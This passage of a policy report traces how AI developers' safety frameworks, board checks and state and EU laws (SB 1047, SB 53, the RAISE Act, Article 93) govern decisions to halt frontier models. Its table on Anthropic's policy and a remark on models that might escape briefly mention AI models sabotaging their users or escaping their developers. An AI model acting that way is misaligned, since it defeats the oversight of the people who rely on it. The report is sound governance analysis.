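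None of the five companies gave an outsider a veto, though they could have done so without a law, for instance by signing a contract that required an auditor to approve each release. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, offered outsiders the largest role. It promised yearly external audits of whether it was following its framework, but the auditors could only report their findings.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

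In 2023 Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case it might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments.

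By version 2.2 the exception was much wider. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

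OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI said in the announcement that it would first confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system, then announce the change publicly, and make the change only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase. It also said it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, a minimum that Anthropic did not set.

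Suppose that Calder, the invented company, adopts OpenAI's exception, and that its safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. A rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60. Under OpenAI's minimum, Calder could lower its own standard to 61 if it judged that criminals would use the rival's model anyway. Any other company with the same exception could do the same, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for all of them. Calder would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

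Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed only their safeguards, not their test for danger. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, so a rival's new model does not make their own look safer. Meta's threshold, however, depends on what rivals have released. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable it, and Meta's duty to stop may never arise. Google DeepMind can also justify a release, under version 3.0 of its rules, partly by how little risk its model adds to that from competitors' models.

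A serious argument for these exceptions is that a company that holds back while an equally dangerous model is on sale loses customers and influence without preventing much harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But the argument is weaker for exceptions to commitments to halt development, because a rival's release does not make it safer to train a model that might escape or be stolen.

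The exceptions made commitments that had looked unilateral partly conditional on rivals' conduct. Anthropic's version is an early form of the sequencing argument, because it lets the company relax its own safeguards but also commits it to ask for a law that would bind everyone. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to pause alone.

### Boards and trusts as internal checks

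With no outside veto, the main check on a chief executive was the company's own board. OpenAI's board was unusual in 2023 because it governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. Altman said that summer that it was important that the board could fire him.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

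A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The dispute was not over a decision to halt, and staff might have accepted a pause in training more readily than the loss of their chief executive, especially if the board had explained it in detail, as it did not do with the dismissal.

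Still, the crisis showed that a board's legal powers may not be enough. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because they needed employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computing power. A board that ordered a long halt against the chief executive's wishes would need the same support. Many employees also held shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published a month later, gave the board an explicit right to reverse safety decisions but did not reduce its dependence on employees and Microsoft.

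Anthropic tried to protect its board from such pressure with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic gave the trustees the power to elect a majority of the board within four years. Because a majority of directors could replace the chief executive, the Trust could have considerable but indirect influence over a halt. Under versions 1 and 2 of the policy, the trustees could read safety reports and comment on changes but could not stop a model themselves. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April 2026 Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers, which gave the trustees better information but still no veto.

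A stronger board would make less difference at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which means who decides and who checks.

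Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A company scores 0% if its framework does not mention a practice, and 50% if it describes the practice in reasonable detail but leaves important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked that it was consistent across companies.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that many of the weaknesses come from choice rather than a lack of known methods.

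Governance had the largest gap of the four areas. The median there was 20%, but combining the companies' best practices would have produced 75%. Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The detailed results bear directly on halt decisions:

- Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model.
- No company scored above 50% for a commitment to halt development when its safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less.
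- Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and it did not make clear whether that officer makes decisions or challenges them.
- Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, had strong provisions for a board committee to oversee risk.
- Seven companies had no provision for internal audit of their AI risk management, including OpenAI and Meta.
- No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

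Most companies could explain how they would decide whether to go ahead, but few committed to stopping under stated conditions. The scores for commitments to halt may have been generous. xAI was one of the four companies that received 50%, although it had promised only that it "may" shut a system down.

The researchers scored only written frameworks, and a company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. For example, xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A threshold can also score well but be too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They also acknowledged that low scores were to be expected because they were comparing a young industry with ones that had managed risk for decades.

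These documents now have some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Violations are easier to prove when a company has firmly committed to halting, so the law gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

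## 2024 and 2025: Company responses to laws that would limit their discretion

California's law on safety frameworks was the state's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. The first was a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 that May. Under it, a court could have ordered a company to withhold a model. Companies that had asked the federal government for oversight in general terms now had to take a position on this specific power, in the state where most of them had their headquarters.

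### What SB 1047 would have moved

The final text, preserved in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million worth of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. It also had to publish a safety protocol describing when it would carry out a full shutdown. Operators of large computing clusters similarly had to be able to shut down a customer's machines.

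These duties concerned the means of halting. The developer would still have chosen what would trigger a halt, as in a voluntary framework, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

The bill limited a company's discretion more once a model existed. It barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Because the ban also covered use, it would probably have applied to a model that a company kept for its own staff.

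SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against a violation before anyone was hurt. The court could have blocked a release, and perhaps also stopped a training run, since developers would have had a duty to take reasonable care before training began. But Calvin, a lawyer for one of the groups that sponsored the bill, pointed out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Californian courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

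Wiener narrowed the bill on 15 August 2024, after months of industry objections. The table compares the final text with the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June.

| | June 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check before release | From 2028, a certificate from an auditor whom a state agency has accredited | None; an auditor reviews compliance once a year |
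| Orders the bill named | Injunction, full shutdown, deletion of the model | Injunction, and any other relief the court thinks appropriate |
| Fines for breaking safety duties | Possible even if nobody was harmed | Only after harm, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | An existing agency, whose rules a board of nine must approve |

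The committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime. It was right that no official would have had to approve a model, but the June version came close to licensing because, from 2028, an auditor could have kept a model off the market by withholding a certificate. Under the final version, a company could have released a model unless someone acted to stop it. Calder, the invented company with a launch planned for 1 June, could have launched on schedule and sent the Attorney General its statement of compliance as late as 1 July.

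The Attorney General would therefore have needed other warnings. The bill would have required companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and protected employees who reported a dangerous model. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, said that in 2022 Microsoft had offered an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. He believed that a law like SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies.

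### Anthropic asks for amendments

In July 2024, Anthropic told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). It objected most to the parts that would have taken the decision to halt away from developers. Anthropic wanted a law that required every large developer to publish a safety protocol but let each developer decide what the protocol contained. Under this proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable.

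Anthropic also asked Wiener to abolish the Frontier Model Division and drop the section on computing clusters, which, among other things, required operators to be able to shut down a customer's machines. It proposed that companies keep a minimal number of copies of a dangerous model under high security instead of deleting it, and that they have 15 days to report an incident. Anthropic did not object to building a shutdown capability for its own models.

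Anthropic noted that its own safety framework was less than a year old and had taken its leaders months to write, yet the first product launch under it had uncovered many ambiguities. It concluded that a new agency, which had never built a frontier model, might well require the wrong safeguards. It also worried that the agency might act on its "political agenda". Anthropic's case in 2024 was therefore based partly on distrust of the government that would hold the power, which was then a Democratic state.

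This is a reasonable case against detailed technical rules, but it is weaker against a power to stop a release, because a judge can forbid a launch without prescribing how to make the model safe. Liability also works poorly for the harms the bill addressed, because a company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people, and payment would not undo it. Anthropic did leave the state room to act against an imminent catastrophe. But a year earlier Amodei had suggested that Congress let companies deploy only models that passed safety tests, which would have meant enforcement before any harm occurred.

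Wiener adopted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter in which Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He saw honesty as the main benefit, because the bill would have made it illegal for a company to mislead the public about its safety protocol or test results, which nothing then prevented. He thought national security questions might belong with the federal government, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

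Anthropic gave qualified support to a law under which a court could stop a model, but that power remained among its concerns. Amodei called the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before harm occurred "a vector for overreach". He thought stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew which practices worked.

### OpenAI and other companies oppose the bill

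OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise. He argued that policy would become weaker and more fragmented if states competed for the few specialists. He also warned of a "patchwork" of state laws and of engineers leaving California.

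A company that sells in every state has good reason to prefer one federal law to 50 different ones. The federal measures Kwon cited were voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills. One bill would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the other two concerned access to research resources and AI education. As Kwon described them, none of these measures would have let an official or a judge stop a model, as SB 1047 would have. Altman had asked senators for such a federal power in 2023, but Kwon did not repeat the request.

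Wiener answered the argument for federal regulation by telling start-up founders that he had no confidence in Washington to regulate AI, The Markup reported. In legislative hearings, he said he wanted a legal duty even for companies that already had good policies, because nobody knew who would be running them in five years or what pressure they would be under to make a profit.

Google and Meta criticized the bill more bluntly. According to The Markup, Google wrote that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta wrote that it would deter innovation. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and a company cannot recall a model from other people's computers. Wiener had allowed for this by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Meta still objected that developers would stop releasing such models for fear of being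 held responsible for what others did with them.

Google's opposition was consistent with its earlier preference for leaving AI to existing regulators. Microsoft's, reported by The Markup, was harder to reconcile with its proposal about a year earlier for a federal agency to license highly capable models. OpenAI answered that it had never asked for a state agency, and Microsoft could have said the same.

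Elon Musk, by contrast, posted on 26 August that California "should probably pass" the bill, and called it a tough call, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The law would probably have applied to xAI's largest models as well as OpenAI's, so he was not asking for a burden on his rivals alone. Although Musk supported a legal duty, the voluntary framework xAI published a year later committed it to less than any major competitor's did.

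### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill was too strict on large models doing basic tasks, since it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

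These reasons differed from OpenAI's. Newsom rejected the view that California had no role in national security questions, and thought a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Taken literally, his objection about small models implied a broader law, which the companies would have liked even less. Their lobbying may still have influenced him, because he was clearly concerned about the industry. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

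### OpenAI's request for preemption

In early 2025 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's executive order, invited suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. In March, OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state rules in exchange for voluntarily giving the federal government access to their models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to passages quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, the relief would cover state rules "that focus on frontier model security", and companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

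OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 by saying that federal regulation should replace state regulation. Its new proposal would instead have replaced state regulation with a voluntary federal partnership. A company that joined would have been exempt from any state power to stop a model on security grounds. Federal testers might have found a danger and warned the company, but OpenAI did not propose letting them block the release.

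The exchange had some merit. Federal agencies know more than a state does about weapons and hostile governments, and an offer of legal protection might have persuaded reluctant companies to give them access. OpenAI also repeated its warning that a patchwork of laws "risks bogging down innovation", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But a single mandatory federal standard would have solved that problem too, so the worry about conflicting state laws explains why OpenAI wanted preemption but not why the federal half of the exchange had to be optional.

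Anthropic was asking for something stronger at the time, though weaker than its 2023 request. After the February 2025 international AI summit in Paris, it called on governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous abilities, including through third-party evaluators. It did not ask for governments to have the power to block a model that failed an evaluation.

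### Altman's testimony in May 2025

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft both called for licensing, a form of prior approval. When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed and warned against federal and state "pre-approval requirements".

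Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), contained no request for an agency, a licence or an audit. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST, the federal measurement agency, needed to set standards for AI, Altman said he didn't think so, but that it could be helpful. The other three witnesses said yes.

Cruz's wording invited a hostile answer because he asked about heavy regulation of AI in general. Altman had wanted licences only for models above a high threshold, and he could have opposed heavy general regulation while still supporting them, but he did not draw that distinction. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", without offering a specific rule.

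He told Schatz that the more he had learned "about how the world works", the more he feared that regulation could go too far. He told Cruz that America's lead over other countries was probably "not a huge amount of time", and that restrictions on data, computing power or products would send customers to foreign competitors. He also worried that the government would set standards before the industry had worked out its own.

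Forecaster Peter Wildeford's main guess, quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, was that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood. Senators had wanted to rein in AI under Biden, but under Trump the discussion was about building it faster.

In 2023 Altman told senators that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. In his 2025 statement he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, and that the abilities that made it useful would also create new risks. By his own account, the period for which he had wanted licences was now close, so his view of how soon the danger would arrive does not explain his change of position.

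His fear of overreach may still have been sincere, because a person can expect dangerous AI soon and also expect regulators to handle it badly. But he did not tell Schatz which regulator or event had led him to this view, so it is hard to know whether his beliefs had changed or he was adjusting his message to a different audience.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. OpenAI had proposed giving the government access to models in return for relief from state law, but the House asked nothing of the companies. The ban would have made a law like SB 1047 unenforceable for a decade, even if Congress passed no AI law to replace it. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt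 the ban.

Anthropic publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In the *New York Times* on 5 June, Amodei called the ban "too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-changing technology. He proposed a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish how they tested their models and reduced the risks, and he accepted that such a law could supersede state laws.

Amodei objected to removing state law without replacing it, but was open to preemption on other terms. He proposed a disclosure law, which would have left every halt decision with the companies. His position still left Anthropic exposed to stricter state laws, which its competitors were trying to avoid, because without the ban any state could pass one until Congress acted. Anthropic later pursued a federal law through a draft bill in October 2026 that would have displaced state frontier laws, as Hashim (2026) describes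 in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

The Senate removed the ban from the budget bill on 1 July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. The ban's supporters failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill in the autumn. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stayed in force unless a judge struck them down.

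### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Legislators narrowed the bill in the Assembly. To answer opponents, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

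The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. It closely resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, the state punishes dishonesty, and the usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days. The main part of Anthropic's proposal that the law leaves out is the rule on liability after a catastrophe.

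SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. If Calder released a model that its framework forbade, the Attorney General could sue for a fine, and Calder could pay it and keep selling the model. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed the European Union's code of practice. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI and Meta both spoke favourably of it. The law left the decision to halt with the companies.

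New York's legislature went further in June 2025 by passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version it passed barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final text of SB 1047 had included much the same power to block a release. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised the New York bill as too broad and worried about the effect of its fines on smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position.

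Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators accepted changes that brought it close to SB 53. They gave up the ban on deploying dangerous models and reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, the law set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The office will be able to collect information and publish reports, but not order a model off the market. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

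The companies' support for these two laws is evidence that they accept some oversight. It is weak evidence of whether they would let an outside body order a halt, because SB 53 never included that power and New York's legislators dropped it from their bill in the deal with Hochul.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it does not have to rely on the company's tests.

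The Commission has more power than California's Attorney General would have had under SB 1047, because it can make the demand without first persuading a judge. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Before acting, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer safeguards instead. Article 93 lets the Commission block deployment but does not require companies to obtain a licence.

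The companies' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. The Commission could now remove a model from the European market, but it cannot stop a laboratory in California from training that model, using it internally or selling it elsewhere.

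In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its most serious risks to be acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, much as they do in their own frameworks, but under the code a regulator can question how they define it.

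Article 93 applies to Meta as much as to the companies that signed the code, so signing did not mean consenting to it. Signing was still a change for OpenAI, because Altman had warned in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. OpenAI and its competitors kept selling there after the Commission gained the power to withdraw a model. This weakens the claim that giving an outside body such power would drive AI companies away, although the Commission's restraint in using it may matter more to them than the text of the law.

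### Political spending on AI laws

Starting in 2025, AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main donors and amounts | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025, chiefly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million | A single, light federal framework in place of state laws |
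| Meta's own groups | $65 million from Meta, including $20 million for California | State candidates who favour the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. OpenAI did not donate as a company, and the Brockmans gave their own money. But in 2023 Brockman had co-written OpenAI's proposal for an international authority with power to inspect and restrict the most capable systems. Two years later he was funding a campaign against Bores, whose bill would have let a court block a dangerous release. He may have objected only to state laws, as OpenAI did, but there was no federal alternative with a similar power.

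Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. It supported the company's stated policy, which by then consisted of transparency rules, controls on chip exports, and opposition to preempting state laws without a federal replacement. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic wanted more regulation than its competitors did, but much weaker evidence that it wanted anyone else to be able to halt its models.

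Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in those elections and pro-safety groups did well.

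## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its 2023 promise to stop training when a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still wanted every leading developer to meet strict safety standards, but it would no longer promise to meet all of them alone.

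### What version 3.0 changed

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn promises about later, more dangerous models but had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
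|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current ASL-3 protections, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, but for well-resourced attackers |
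| Sabotage the work of a company or government that relies on it | Describe the risk and its monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automate AI research | Pursue better security, keep fuller records of its AI development, and publish reports | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, the company's own insiders and the model itself |

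The two columns differ most in the last row. Williams and Freund observed that the old policy's next security standard would have protected a model's weights against theft by hostile states. That standard now appears only among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these "unilaterally".

In the document that dropped its promise to pause alone, Anthropic also wrote that the best way to carry out the recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which companies had to argue that their systems were safe, and whether the arguments were good enough. As with licensing, people outside the company would judge the danger, but Anthropic did not say whether a developer would have to stop if its argument failed.

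The promise to pause survived in an appendix on competitors, under narrower conditions. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined roughly as those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
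- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay its own models until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of this requires Anthropic to pause in a close race against a careless rival. Williams and Freund described the change as a reversal of the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. The old duty to pause would have applied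 in that situation, but the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

### Reports in place of a pause

Anthropic offered more information in return. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, in which it must explain why the benefits justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic called these goals "not hard commitments". One was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

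The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to develop or release a model. They need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when they justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks. This check is useful because a company in a race will be tempted to use that argument to justify almost anything. Anthropic did not say who decides whether a decision relies on the argument enough to require approval.

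An outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer sees an almost complete copy and may publish criticism of the report and the company, though not confidential details, but cannot stop a model they find too dangerous. Anthropic said it was treating these reviews as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures existed for them.

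### The argument for waiting until rivals stop too

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that its capability thresholds had produced ambiguous results, when it had expected clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

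Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to build some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

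According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that staff had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would force the company into a long pause. A strict rule could therefore have made the company's risk assessments less honest.

These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor.

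The full sequencing argument is that a pause by one leading developer would do little to reduce the danger, and may even increase it, because the danger depends on what all of them do. The company that paused would lose customers, researchers and influence that it could have used to make AI safer. On this view, a company should not pause until a law or an agreement binds its rivals, and should work towards one in the meantime.

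### A race between two companies

Suppose Calder, the invented company, has one equally advanced rival, Dunmore. Each must choose whether to pause training for a year and improve its safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both continue and 2% if both pause. If only one pauses, the chance is 8%, because the other still builds a dangerous model.

Each company loses one point for every percentage point of danger. The two also split 20 points for customers, talent and influence. They get 10 each if they make the same choice, but if only one pauses, it gets 2 and its rival gets 18.

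| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Calder's score | Dunmore's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2% | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Only Calder pauses | 8% | 2 − 8 = −6 | 18 − 8 = 10 |
| Only Dunmore pauses | 8% | 18 − 8 = 10 | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Both continue | 10% | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Calder scores higher by continuing, whether Dunmore continues (0 instead of −6) or pauses (10 instead of 8). Dunmore faces the same choice, so both continue and score 0, although a joint pause would have given each 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

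A law could solve the problem by fining any company that continued. If the fine took away more than 6 points, each company would do better to pause whatever the other did. Calder could sincerely lobby for this law while training its next model, because it would get 8 points under the law and −6 if it paused alone. A chief executive who asks for binding rules but refuses to stop first may therefore be consistent.

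Anthropic made a stronger claim, that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In the example, the risk of catastrophe after a lone pause would then be, say, 12% instead of 8%. Even a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would continue, because the risk would be lower if it did, at 10%. The actual figure depends on how much the careful company's safety research helps everyone and how much its progress pushes its rivals to go faster. Anthropic gave no estimate of either when it announced the change, and it had a commercial interest in the answer.

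The example also leaves out how pausing alone might affect governments. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. If Calder's pause quickly led to a law that stopped Dunmore too, Calder would score 8 instead of −6. On these numbers, pausing alone would be worthwhile if the chance of such a law was above about 43%. Few companies would have put the chance that high in February 2026, but a serious accident or a change of government could raise it.

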